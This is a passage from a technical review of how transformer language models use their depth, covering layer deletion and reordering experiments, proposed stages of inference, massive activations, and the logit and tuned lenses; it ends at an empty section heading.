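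Neighbouring MLPs in the first half of the network seem to do overlapping work, while those in the second half are more specialised. Yet the layers just after the midpoint are also highly robust to deletion and swapping. Layers can therefore be robust without doing the same work as their neighbours, which a researcher who ran only the deletion test would miss. In the second half, the outputs of the attention layers became more alike from layer to layer in GPT-2 XL but less alike in Pythia 1.4B. Lad and colleagues suspect that this is related to GPT-2 XL having more layers.

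### Rearranging the middle of a network

Changing one layer or one pair leaves most of the computation in place. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) instead rearranged whole ranges of layers, mainly in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model that produces representations of text rather than continuing it. In the analogy behind the title, the layers are painters who pass a canvas down a line, each adding a few strokes or leaving it unchanged.

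In each experiment, the researchers altered a range of layers centred on the middle of the network and ran the first and last few layers as usual. They scored Llama 2 7B on five benchmarks, scaled each score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the intact model's performance, and then took the median. The table lists the interventions from least to most harmful for Llama 2 7B.

| Intervention on the middle layers | Result |
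|---|---|
| Run them in parallel, average the outputs, and repeat this three times | Least harmful overall |
| Run them in random order | Slow decline, close to the best |
| Run them in reverse order | Slow decline, somewhat worse than random order |
| Run them in parallel once and average the outputs | Worse than reverse order |
| Skip them | Worse than running them in parallel |
| Replace each with a copy of the centre layer | Rapid fall to the level of guessing |

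Both reorderings did less harm than skipping the same layers. The layers were therefore still useful when they received states from the wrong depth, which is good evidence that the middle layers share a space. Sun and colleagues also found that states throughout the middle of Llama 2 had high cosine similarity to one another, while those near the two ends formed separate groups. In the 40-layer version, the boundaries fell after layer 0, after layer 3 and before the last one or two layers. This similarity alone would be weaker evidence than the reordering results, because each state contains most of the one before it.

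The parallel experiment is harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose that M layers all receive the same state h, and that each layer's output includes the residual stream it was given. The average of their outputs is then

h + (F_a(h) + F_b(h) + …) / M

Averaging the outputs of M parallel layers divides each layer's addition by M. With ten layers, each contributes a tenth of what it computed, so the result is closer to skipping the layers than the word "parallel" suggests. Running the group again adds another portion. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of repetitions grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, as one would expect if repetition mainly restored the size lost to averaging. Their own explanation is that some layers contribute only after others have prepared a suitable input. A single parallel run that summed the additions instead of averaging them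 would help separate the two explanations.

Skipping the same percentage of layers had a similar effect in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B under the same interventions, but Pythia 6.9B was less robust, particularly to changes in layer order. Belrose and colleagues had found that deleting a single layer barely affected the same Pythia model, so a model that tolerates small changes can still be sensitive to larger ones.

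Sun and colleagues fine-tuned shortened versions of Llama 2 7B for one pass over the training questions of ARC, a benchmark of science exam questions. This improved the models that had lost fewer than 30% of their layers and made the others worse. The standard BERT evaluation also fine-tunes the model for each task, so the BERT results may partly reflect adaptation to the new arrangement rather than the original weights alone. In another experiment, which froze BERT's layers and trained only a new output layer, repeated parallel runs sometimes outperformed the intact model.

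### Which tasks suffer most

In most of these experiments, scores fell most steeply on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, and on ARC. Scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test commonsense judgements about everyday text, fell more slowly. Sun and colleagues conclude that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on layer order than what they call "semantic" tasks do.

In its simplest form, the refinement view predicts that layer order doesn't matter. Suppose one layer closes half the remaining distance to a fixed target and another closes a quarter. The first leaves 1/2 of the distance and the second leaves 3/4, so together they leave 3/8 in either order. If order does matter for a task, some layers must depend on results from particular earlier layers, as in an ordinary step-by-step computation.

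But the tasks also differ in length. A model has to write out a whole solution to a GSM8K problem, while on HellaSwag it only has to choose among a few endings. If a damaged model got each token right 98% of the time, with independent errors, it would complete a 50-token solution without a mistake only about 36% of the time. A small error rate per token could therefore cause a large drop on GSM8K even if no single prediction involved much reasoning. Length can't explain the decline on ARC, which is multiple-choice like HellaSwag.

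Sun and colleagues print one solution that shows the kind of error involved. The problem asks for the total cost of three sets of clothes. With some of its middle layers running in parallel, Llama 2 7B set up the right multiplications but got the answers wrong, giving 50.50 instead of 49.50 for three times 16.50, and 142 instead of 126 for three times 42. This fits the idea that arithmetic needs several layers in sequence, though it is only one example.

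Deleting layers can also damage a model's factual knowledge. In their review of earlier research, Sun and colleagues describe *Shortened LLaMA* (Kim and colleagues, 2024), which permanently removed whole layers to make a model faster and then retrained what was left. The pruned models were worse at answering factual questions and writing long responses, and retraining didn't restore these abilities. Factual recall would probably suffer more from deletion than from reordering, because deletion removes whatever facts a layer's weights store, while reordering keeps those weights. Multi-step reasoning could suffer from both.

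How harmful a deletion appears can also depend on the measure. Kim and colleagues found that, in models with more than 5 billion parameters, removing attention and MLP modules separately gave better task accuracy than removing whole layers, but worse perplexity. Anyone claiming that a layer is redundant therefore has to specify what the model can still do without it.

### Repeating layers without retraining

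Replacing a range of middle layers with copies of the centre layer was by far the most damaging intervention Sun and colleagues tried. They conclude that the middle layers perform different functions. This must be true in a strict sense, because replacing one layer with another would change nothing if they all computed the same function. But the amount of damage is a poor measure of how different the layers are.

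Repeating a layer in place of others is much worse than skipping those layers. Both interventions lose whatever the replaced layers would have computed, so the extra copies must do harm of their own. Sun and colleagues compared the states in Llama 2 7B after skipping a few middle layers and after replacing them with copies. Skipping preserved the usual pattern of similarity between layers. With the copies, successive states drifted apart, and their variance rose sharply in the last two layers. Their explanation is that repetition pushes the state out of the shared space, as if one painter had drawn the same wheels on the canvas several times.

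Accumulation alone could produce much of this effect, because repeated runs of one layer tend to add similar vectors, as *Loop-μP* measured in looped transformers. The repeated layer's update might be useful but too large in total. Jastrzębski and colleagues also had to scale down the output of their repeated ResNet block.

A fairer test therefore needs damping, which limits how far each extra run can move the state. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, for example, uses interpolation for this purpose. In a simple version, if S(s) is the result of running a block on the state s, the next state is

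s + α(S(s) − s)

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 1 this is ordinary repetition, and with α = 0 the extra run has no effect.

Repeating a layer with its second output scaled by a very small α barely changes anything, so only an improvement is informative, and even that needs a control. Suppose that running a layer a second time at half strength improves the predictions. If multiplying the layer's original output by 1.5 improves them just as much, the layer's additions were too small, and applying it to its own output gained nothing. Evidence of refinement would require the second run to respond to errors that the first run left uncorrected.

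Results without damping vary with depth. Sun and colleagues ran layers of Llama 2 7B two or three times, keeping the rest of the network, to see whether repetition could improve performance, but it stayed below that of the original model. Even repeating only the centre layer three times did some harm. Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a block twice in a row, so a block of three would run as 5-5-6-6-7-7. In the second half of the network, repeating a block of five layers this way consistently lowered the entropy of the predictions, meaning the model concentrated its probability on fewer tokens.

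Lower entropy means that a model is more confident, not necessarily more accurate. But Lad and colleagues also report better benchmark scores when the repeated block lay at about 80–90% of the network's depth, and show results for Qwen 2.5 models on HellaSwag. Late layers may tolerate repetition better because they largely make some tokens more likely and others less, and doing more of this still favors the same prediction. There is less reason to repeat a middle layer that builds an intermediate result. However, the two studies used different models and repeated layers in different ways, so depth may not be the only reason their results differ.

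### Other explanations for the robustness

Refinement is one explanation for why networks survive these changes. The alternatives include an ensemble of shallow paths, redundancy created by dropout, additions too small to matter, and later layers that compensate for damage. Accuracy after a deletion can't distinguish them well, but the states inside the damaged network can. Write h'_m for the state that enters layer m after layer l has been deleted. The final state then changes by exactly

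−F_l(h_l) + the sum over all later layers m of [F_m(h'_m) − F_m(h_m)]

The first term is the missing addition. The second is the change in what all the later layers add in response.

Suppose again that a one-number state starts at 8 and should reach 10. Three layers each close half of the remaining distance, adding 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the state ends at 9.75. If the first layer is missing, the other two add 1 and 0.5, and the state ends at 9.5. The network lost an addition of 1, but the later layers made up 0.75 of it. Now suppose that the three layers always add 1, 0.5 and 0.25, whatever they receive. With all three layers, the state still ends at 9.75, but without the first it ends at 8.75, because the later layers don't make up any of the loss.

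An ensemble whose members act independently resembles the second version. Later additions should stay nearly the same after a deletion, and the network survives because many other additions support the same answer. Veit and colleagues' main evidence for an ensemble is that error rises smoothly as blocks are deleted, but refinement also predicts a smooth rise. In the halving example, deleting one layer and then a second raises the remaining distance from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1. Measuring how later blocks respond to a deletion would distinguish the two explanations better than adding points to the error curve. Lad and colleagues also favour an ensemble explanation for language models, in which several pathways contribute to the same output, but they link it to self-repair, the tendency of later components to make up for damage to earlier ones. Self-repair is a separate claim, because a pathway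 can keep supporting an answer without changing in response to the damage.

Neither dropout nor stochastic depth seems necessary for a network to tolerate layer deletion. Dropout randomly switches off individual units during training, and stochastic depth does the same to whole layers, so either could teach a network not to rely on any one part. But Veit and colleagues trained their ResNets without stochastic depth, and adding it improved resilience to deletion only slightly. Lad and colleagues mention that GPT-2, unlike Pythia, was trained with dropout, yet Pythia models also survive the loss of most single layers. Training methods may still affect how robust a network is. The cleanest test in language models would be to train the same model with and without dropout and compare the damage from deleting layers.

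If a layer's addition is small, deleting that layer tells us little, because the deletion would have little effect in any case. This probably explains some of the robustness of later layers in language models, where *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that additions shrink relative to the residual stream. It can't explain all of the robustness, because the additions matter in combination. Deleting twenty blocks severely damaged a ResNet, and Llama 2 did better with its middle layers in the wrong order than without them. A useful control would replace a layer's addition with one of the same magnitude from a different text. If that were as harmless as deletion, the addition would be too small to matter. If it did much more harm, the network must be sensitive to changes of that size, and its tolerance of deletion would need another explanation.

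Compensation is the alternative explanation that is hardest to distinguish from refinement, because a layer that refines an estimate will also correct some damage. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major open-source models. Suppose a layer normally cancels 80% of what the previous layer wrote, and does so only when that contribution is present in the stream. Deleting the earlier layer removes both the contribution and the cancellation, so the net loss is only 20% of the original addition. The deletion looks mild even though the addition was large, and the two layers were not moving steadily towards an answer, because the second removed most of what the first added.

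Some apparent compensation is only a change of scale. Suppose the final state has a length of 10, including a component of length 3 at right angles to everything else. Removing that component shortens the state to about 9.5, so the final normalisation enlarges the remaining contributions by about 5%. The correct token's score can recover slightly even though no later layer has responded to the damage. Researchers can rule this out by holding the normalisation scale fixed, as they do for direct logit attribution.

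Disturbing the state in many directions, instead of deleting a particular layer, could help distinguish refinement from a more specific kind of backup. A backup component that takes over when a certain attention head fails should respond to the loss of that head's output but not to most other disturbances of the same size. Layers that refine an estimate should reduce many kinds of error, including errors that no missing layer would cause. They should also bring the prediction closer to its final form when the network is intact.

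## Whether different depths do different work

Deleting or swapping layers does the most damage near the two ends of a language model. Partly for this reason, Lad and colleagues divide the layers into stages of inference, each a range of layers that does a recognisable kind of work. This seems to conflict with the refinement view, in which every layer has the same job of improving the current estimate. Lad and colleagues describe a tension between that view and the "circuit" hypothesis, in which particular components have specialised roles. One such component is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it.

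The two views are compatible if refinement means only small updates in a shared space. But if some layers only prepare information for later layers, the decoded prediction may not improve at each of those layers.

### Four stages and the measurements behind them

Lad and colleagues call their stages detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. Each has its own evidence.

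Detokenization joins up tokens that belong together, such as the pieces of a long word or the two halves of a name. This should require attention to nearby tokens, so the researchers measured how much attention each token pays to the 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens before it. Attention was most local in the early layers and became less so with depth. They also found a head in the early layers of Pythia 2.8B that moves information from the earlier pieces of a word like "circumnavigate" to its last piece. The head didn't show this pattern on control sequences without a multi-token word. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* objects that a fall in local attention might only mean that later heads attend to more distant context, so it doesn't show that the model has finished gathering information.

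In feature engineering, the model computes properties of the text that it will need later, such as which sense of a word applies. Lad and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to classify whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. The logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions at the middle layers, so these layers seemed to contain the meaning without yet using it to choose the next token. The later fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the model discards the information, because a linear probe can also fail when the information is present but encoded nonlinearly.

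Prediction ensembling starts around the middle of the network, where the logit lens's predictions begin to converge on the final one. Lad and colleagues link this to "prediction neurons" in the MLPs. When a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of a fixed vector, w_out, to the residual stream. Multiplying w_out by the output matrix W_U shows how the neuron would change each token's score. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens and hardly affects the rest, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers the scores of a few. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint and are densest at roughly 85% of the network's depth, and the logit lens's prediction approaches the final one fastest where their density is rising.

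To see whether these neurons work together, the researchers trained probes to predict from 32 of them whether the next token would end in "-ing". Among single neurons, suppression neurons gave the best predictions, about as accurate as the model's, and groups of prediction neurons sometimes beat the model. The comparison favors the probes, because each made only a yes-or-no prediction while the model had to choose from its whole vocabulary. Still, the results show that the relevant information is spread over several neurons.

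Residual sharpening happens in roughly the last tenth of the network. Prediction neurons become rarer there, suppression neurons outnumber them, and the MLPs' outputs grow. Lad and colleagues suggest that these layers remove features that are no longer needed and lower the scores of unlikely tokens. The proportions of both neuron types vary widely between model families. In the best Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, several times the proportions in GPT-2 and Pythia.

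Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate and that several stages can occur within one layer. Their curves are averages, so individual tokens may take different paths. The preprint's abstract called the stages a framework, but the abstract of the published version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, presents them as a hypothesis. "Hypothesis" fits the evidence better, because most of the measurements change gradually with depth and no single one separates all four stages. The number four therefore depends partly on which measurements the researchers chose.

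### Massive activations and the compressed middle

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives a different account, which ties the stage boundaries to an event in the residual stream. It divides depth into mixing (up to about 20%), compression (20–85%) and refinement (85–100%). Compression begins when one token, usually the special marker at the start of the text, acquires massive activations. These values are thousands of times larger than usual and make that token's state vector far longer than all the others.

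When the large state appears, many heads start to put most of their attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Because the vector that attention copies from this token is close to zero, a head that attends to it adds almost nothing. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues therefore describe sinks as a way to switch off mixing between tokens. Sinks also complicate the evidence for detokenization, since a head that moves its attention to the first token pays less attention to nearby tokens without gathering any wider context.

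Compression has a precise meaning here. Put the states of all tokens at one layer into a matrix, one row per token, and let p_j be the share of the total squared length that lies along the matrix's j-th principal direction. The matrix entropy is

H = −(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + …)

Low entropy means that a few directions account for nearly everything. Now let M be the squared length of the first token's state, R the total squared length of the others, and α the fraction of R that lies along the first token's direction. That direction alone captures M + αR, and the leading principal direction captures at least as much as any other, so

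p_1 ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

A single very long state can therefore make the entropy low. Suppose the first token's state has length 100, a hundred other tokens have states of length 1, and all 101 states are at right angles to one another. Then M is 10,000, R is 100 and α is 0, so one direction accounts for 99% of the squared length and the entropy is about 0.15 bits. If the first token's state also had length 1, the entropy would be about 6.7 bits.

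The other hundred states are identical in both cases. This is a serious limitation of the measure, which can indicate extreme compression even when the states for the actual text are as varied as before. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that αR was small compared with M throughout the compressed layers, so the entropy drop they measured comes almost entirely from the first token. Computing the entropy without that token would show whether the others are compressed too.

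There is strong evidence that massive activations cause the measured changes. In six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, the first token's state grew in the same layers in which entropy fell, with an average correlation of −0.9 between the two changes. When the researchers removed only what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B, entropy stayed near 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and attention sinks no longer formed. Some models, including Pythia 410M, build up massive activations in several steps, and the researchers had to remove all of these contributions to eliminate the compression.

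The evidence linking compression to useful computation is weaker. Linear probes trained to answer the science questions in ARC were most accurate at 25–75% of depth, within the compressed range. Logit-lens accuracy on the same questions stayed flat in the larger models until 40–60% of depth, then rose sharply. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues conclude that compression helps tasks such as classification and retrieval, whereas choosing the next token also needs the later layers. But the peak in probe accuracy and the massive activations could occur in the same layers for unrelated reasons. Repeating the probes after removing the massive activations would test the connection directly.

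### Measuring how widely attention spreads

The mixing phase is the part of this account that depends on how attention is distributed, and the Mixing Score measures this. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues defined it as the average entropy of a head's attention weights. Later tokens can attend to more positions, which raises their maximum entropy, so Blayney and colleagues divide each token's entropy by the largest value it could have. For a text of T tokens,

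Mixing Score = average over i = 2, …, T of H(a_i) / log i

where a_i is the row of weights that token i gives to itself and the tokens before it, and H(a_i) is the entropy of those weights. The average leaves out the first token, which can attend only to itself.

Take the fourth token of a text, and suppose it gives its four available positions weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy of this row in bits is

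½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75

The maximum for four positions is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the row scores 1.75 / 2 = 0.875. Equal weights would score 1, and weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 would score about 0.12.

That last row scores 0.12 wherever the large weight falls, even though a head that attends mostly to the first token is acting as a sink and moves almost nothing, while one that attends mostly to the previous token may be copying something important. This matters for the refinement phase, where Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found many heads that attend sharply to the current or previous token. These heads are especially common in models with rotary position encoding (RoPE), a widely used way to include token positions in attention. In those models the score stays low after the sinks fade, so it can show where mixing stops but not where the compressed phase ends.

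### What the second half of the network contributes

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* finds a single sharp change in the effect of layers, near the middle of the network. Its main experiments use Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems. The researchers chose a point in the text, skipped one layer for every token up to that point, and measured the effect on the tokens after it. The effect could be considerable when the skipped layer was in the first half of the network, but there was barely any for layers in the second half, except some near the very top.

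Layers in the second half still affected the prediction at the current position, and they depended little on one another. The logit lens started to approach the final prediction at about the depth where these layers begin. The study concludes that they mainly adjust the current prediction and don't compute intermediate results for later use. This fits with how updates shrink around the midpoint and start to reinforce the existing state instead of partly erasing it.

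If a model solves a problem in steps, harder problems should need more layers, because a layer can only use results from layers before it. For example, to name the capital of the country where a certain singer was born, a model might first find the country. The study summarises depth use with a score

d = (1·e_1 + 2·e_2 + … + L·e_L) / (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_L)

where e_l is the effect of layer l on later tokens. In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If a harder question reversed the effects, it would be 3. In practice, the score rose neither with the difficulty of mathematics problems nor with the number of steps in factual questions.

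This is evidence against the idea that models automatically spend more layers on harder problems, but it doesn't rule out step-by-step computation. The researchers used only 20 examples at each level of difficulty. An extra step in two or three layers of a large model would also hardly change an average over all its layers. A model that answered the harder questions from memory, or got them wrong, would show no increase either.

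The same researchers asked whether deeper models perform new kinds of computation. They trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the much smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for every pair of layers. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway up the small model best predicted one halfway up the large model. They infer that the larger model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers. The pattern suggests that both models develop their representations in the same order. But anything new in the larger model would appear as prediction error, so the error at the best-matching layers is better evidence of whether it computes anything new than the position of those layers.

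How a transformer uses its depth may also depend on its training. Small transformers trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, which shares weights between layers, and when training didn't require the models to predict the text of the question. These observations come from only four problems, but they make it less likely that transformers must use their depth in a fixed way.

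### Early guesses and later revisions

Refinement suggests that a model starts with a rough version of its answer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues looked for such early answers in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), using the tuned lens on four models, including Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. After Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Nearly 80% of these early predictions changed by the last layer, and early predictions of rarer tokens almost always changed. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues call this process "Guess-then-Refine".

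It is doubtful whether the model itself makes these guesses. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. If a layer's state contained no information about the context, the lens's best output would be the average of the model's final predictions, in which common tokens have the highest probabilities. The lens would then rank the same common token first for every prompt, even if the network had computed no such guess. Gupta and colleagues report that their checks on the lens confirm that the results reflect the information in early layers. But early layers that contained little information would also produce this pattern, so the experiment can't show that later layers correct an earlier guess.

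Their finding about multiple-choice tasks is better supported because they also intervened on the model. According to the tuned lens, a model first moves the permitted answers to the top of its ranking, usually within the first half of its layers, and then chooses among them. To test this without the lens, they gave Pythia 6.9B a question with the options A, B, C and D, and replaced the state at the answer position with one from a sentiment task whose options were "positive" and "negative". When they replaced the state in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. When they replaced it after a certain depth, the model answered "positive" or "negative".

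Some change of this kind had to occur. The final state fully determines the prediction, so replacing it must produce the answer from the sentiment task, while replacing a state near the start leaves many layers in which attention can bring back the original question. The depth of the change is the informative part, and it closely matched the depth where the lens showed all the options at the top. Later layers no longer replace the set of possible answers, even though the correct options are still available in the prompt.

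Gupta and colleagues also found that the number of layers used varies from token to token. When a factual answer had several tokens, as in "New York City", the first took more layers to appear near the top of the ranking than the rest. This makes sense, because "New" and "York" make "City" much easier to predict. Function words such as "the" appeared near the top at earlier layers than nouns and verbs. The lens's bias toward common tokens may partly explain this second result, because a lens that outputs "the" at early layers for most prompts will be right early whenever the answer is "the".

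These findings are compatible with the flat depth scores in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* because the two studies measured different things. Gupta and colleagues recorded the depth at which the eventual token becomes readable, whereas the depth score measures which layers affect later tokens. An easy token can become readable halfway up the network while the remaining layers run as usual. The decoded answer settles at different depths for different tokens, which is also a reason to treat stage boundaries as averages over tokens.

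### Refinement within stages

The four studies place their boundaries at different depths, partly because they define a boundary in different ways.

| Study | Approximate boundary | What changes there |
|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | After the early layers | Attention becomes less local |
| Lad and colleagues | 50% of depth | Decoded predictions start to converge |
| Lad and colleagues | 90% | Suppression neurons take over |
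| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | 20% | Massive activations appear |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | 85% | Lengths of token states even out |
| *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* | 50% | Layers stop affecting later tokens |
| Gupta and colleagues | 50% or earlier, in multiple-choice tasks | The permitted answers are all at the top |

Three of the studies find a change around the middle of the network. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also see next-token predictions start to improve there, but they don't count this as a boundary because massive activations neither appear nor disappear there.

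Stages can be reconciled with refinement if layers refine an estimate within each stage and the thing they estimate changes between stages. Early layers might refine a representation of the current word, middle layers a set of facts about the context, and late layers the scores of possible next tokens. This is close to Greff and colleagues' account of ResNets. But a probe fitted in one stage of a ResNet won't run in the next, because the state's dimensions change. In a transformer, the dimensions stay the same, so a tool fitted at any layer will run at every other layer and return a result, whether or not the result means anything.

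If the reconciliation is right, a layerwise tool should transfer to other layers in its own stage and fail across a boundary. A test of this has to control for distance, because gradual drift in the representations would also make a tool worse the further it is from the layer where it was fitted. Suppose there is a boundary between layers 16 and 17. Moving a probe from layer 14 to layer 16 and moving another from layer 16 to layer 18 both cover two layers, but only the second move crosses the boundary. If the second probe does much worse than the first, that supports a stage boundary. If both get worse by about the same amount, drift is enough to explain the result.

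Lad and colleagues offer indirect support for such blocks. They compared layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers treat the same inputs as similar or different. The layers formed groups with high similarity within each group. But CKA ignores rotations, so a layer that turned every state by 90 degrees would look identical to the previous layer, even though a probe fitted before the turn would fail after it. Massive activations alone could also create a block if the comparison included the first token, because CKA gives the most weight to the states that vary most.

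The proposed boundaries don't all imply that tools should fail in the same way:

- At 20%, the change that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe happens mainly in the first token's state. A probe fitted to other tokens might cross this boundary without trouble.
- Around 50%, layers appear to change what they contribute more than how they encode it. Sun and colleagues' shuffling experiment supports this, because it moved Llama 2's layers across the midpoint and did only gradual harm.
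- At 85%, the states of ordinary tokens have become much longer. If they tripled in length, a steering vector of fixed size would have a third of its former relative size, even if its direction still meant the same thing.

So layers can do different work and still share a space, and the reconciliation is too simple if it treats every stage boundary as a change of coordinates.

The boundaries may also differ in newer architectures. Most of the evidence comes from GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen models released between 2019 and 2025. In 2026, Blayney and colleagues examined a non-looped model based on the more recent Nanochat design, as a control for their looped models. They attribute the differences between its stages and those of older language models to architectural changes such as value embeddings, which are extra token-specific vectors that feed into attention. Huginn-0125 normalises the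 residual stream at every layer, which suppresses massive activations, and its mixing pattern didn't match that of any non-looped model that they knew of. Percentages of depth measured in Llama or Pythia are therefore an unreliable guide to where a tool will stop working in a model with a different design.

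## Reading a next-token prediction from every layer

Much of the evidence for stages of inference comes from lenses, which turn an intermediate state into next-token probabilities. In many models, these decoded predictions improve steadily from layer to layer, which is the most familiar evidence for refinement. But researchers add the lens to the model, so some of the improvement may come from the lens itself.

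### The logit lens

The logit lens follows from the residual sum. Starting from the state h_l, the model's output is

p = softmax(LN(h_l + F_l(h_l) + … + F_L(h_L)) W_U)

The lens sets all of these remaining additions to zero:

LogitLens(h_l) = softmax(LN(h_l) W_U)

After the last layer, no additions remain, so the lens reproduces the model's output exactly. At earlier layers, the formula doesn't guarantee a meaningful result.

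In 2020, nostalgebraist found that the results were often meaningful in GPT-2. The post, *interpreting GPT*, mostly uses the largest, 48-layer version of the model and decodes part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. Some early layers gave nonsense, and others gave words of roughly the right kind. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", one early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers converged on the correct "oregressive". The model's final top prediction usually ranked near the top by the middle of the network. nostalgebraist compared this to the Universal Transformer, an earlier design that refines a guess by repeating one layer, although GPT-2's layers all have separate weights.

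The input token almost never ranked first in the lens's output, even after the first layer. The lens therefore didn't show each input token gradually turning into a prediction, although GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and decode tokens. The post at first concluded that the model discards its input immediately, but a later addition softened this. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, and in a text that used the rare word "plasma" twice, the first occurrence was very well preserved. This may be how the model keeps a rare word available for copying.

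nostalgebraist also pointed out that a model could do exactly the same computation as GPT-2 and defeat the lens, by rotating the state at every layer. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't. Residual connections make it easy to leave the state in the same coordinates. Weight decay, a training penalty on the squares of the weights, also makes it cheaper to spread a change over many layers. If one weight of 1 does a job, the penalty is 1, but if four layers share it with weights of 1/4, the penalty is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4. Both are reasons to expect a shared space and small updates, but neither forces a model to have them.

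### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens works poorly on several other models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and tried a variant that keeps the last layer and skips only the ones before it, which helped only partly. In one example from Belrose and colleagues, the lens's predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B made no sense before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers.

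Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens is biased. Averaged over many positions, it gives some tokens more probability than the model does and others less. They measured the bias with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

bias at layer l = sum over all tokens v of p(v) log₂(p(v) / q_l(v))

Here p(v) is the average probability that the model gives token v, and q_l(v) is the average that the lens gives it. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens gives tokens, on a geometric average weighted by p(v), one sixteenth of the average probability that the model gives them. The average predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which is 75 times larger, differ by only 0.0068 bits. Belrose and colleagues argue that, because of this bias, the lens's successive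 outputs can't be read as beliefs that change in response to evidence. Anyone who knows the bias can predict the direction in which the outputs will move, and a rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction.

They give three reasons for the failures. The first is that the average of what later layers add may not be zero. The logit lens, like zero ablation, removes this average along with the rest of what those layers add.

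Transformer states also often contain a few outlier dimensions, whose values vary far more than the rest. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4. Outlier dimensions can distort the reading because the final normalisation divides the state by its overall size. Suppose a state has 999 coordinates of size about 1 and one of size 300 that later layers would remove. Normalising before those layers remove it shrinks the other coordinates to about a tenth of their usual size, which flattens the prediction.

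The remaining cause is representation drift, a gradual change across layers in how the model encodes the same information. Belrose and colleagues measured it by comparing the covariance matrices of the states at different layers. A covariance matrix records how much the states vary in each direction. In Pythia 12B, matrices from layers farther apart were less alike, even with the outlier dimensions excluded. There was often a sharp change at the final layer, whose coordinates the logit lens uses.

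Covariance is an indirect measure of drift. A layer could swap the meanings of two directions that vary equally and leave the covariance matrix unchanged, even though a fixed readout would confuse them. A layer could also double the spread along one direction, changing the covariance without changing what the direction represents.

### Adding a learned translator

The tuned lens corrects for these problems in two steps. Replacing the missing additions with a learned constant b_l, instead of zero, gives LogitLens(h_l + b_l). Multiplying the state by a learned matrix A_l, which can rotate, stretch or mix its coordinates, then gives

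TunedLens(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

Belrose and colleagues call the pair (A_l, b_l) the translator for layer l.

A small example without normalisation shows what each part does. Suppose there are three possible tokens, with output directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1). A token's score is the dot product of its direction with the state. For the state (0, 2), the scores are 0, 2 and −2, so the logit lens gives B a probability of

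e² / (e⁰ + e² + e⁻²) ≈ 87%

and gives A about 12%. If the remaining layers add (3, 0) to every state, the final state is (3, 2) and the model predicts A with 73%. The constant b = (3, 0) corrects the lens completely.

Now suppose the remaining layers instead rotate every state a quarter turn clockwise, taking (x, y) to (y, −x). The state (0, 2) becomes (2, 0), and the model predicts A with 87% probability. Adding a constant of (2, −2) would correct the reading for this state, but not for others. For example, the layers take (2, 0) to (0, −2), which decodes to C, whereas adding the constant would give (4, −2), which decodes to A. A translator that has learned the rotation reads both states correctly.

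Training minimises the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's, averaged over many texts. In the rotation example, this divergence is about 2.2 bits for the logit lens and zero for the learned rotation. Belrose and colleagues trained the lens on the model's own predictions instead of the true next tokens, so that training wouldn't push the lens to learn things the model hasn't learned.

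Each translator started as the identity, which makes it a plain logit lens, and was trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each while the model stayed frozen. A translator is much smaller than a new output matrix. For the largest GPT-2, whose states have 1,600 numbers, the matrix A_l has about 2.6 million entries, while a new output matrix would have about 80 million.

### What the tuned lens found

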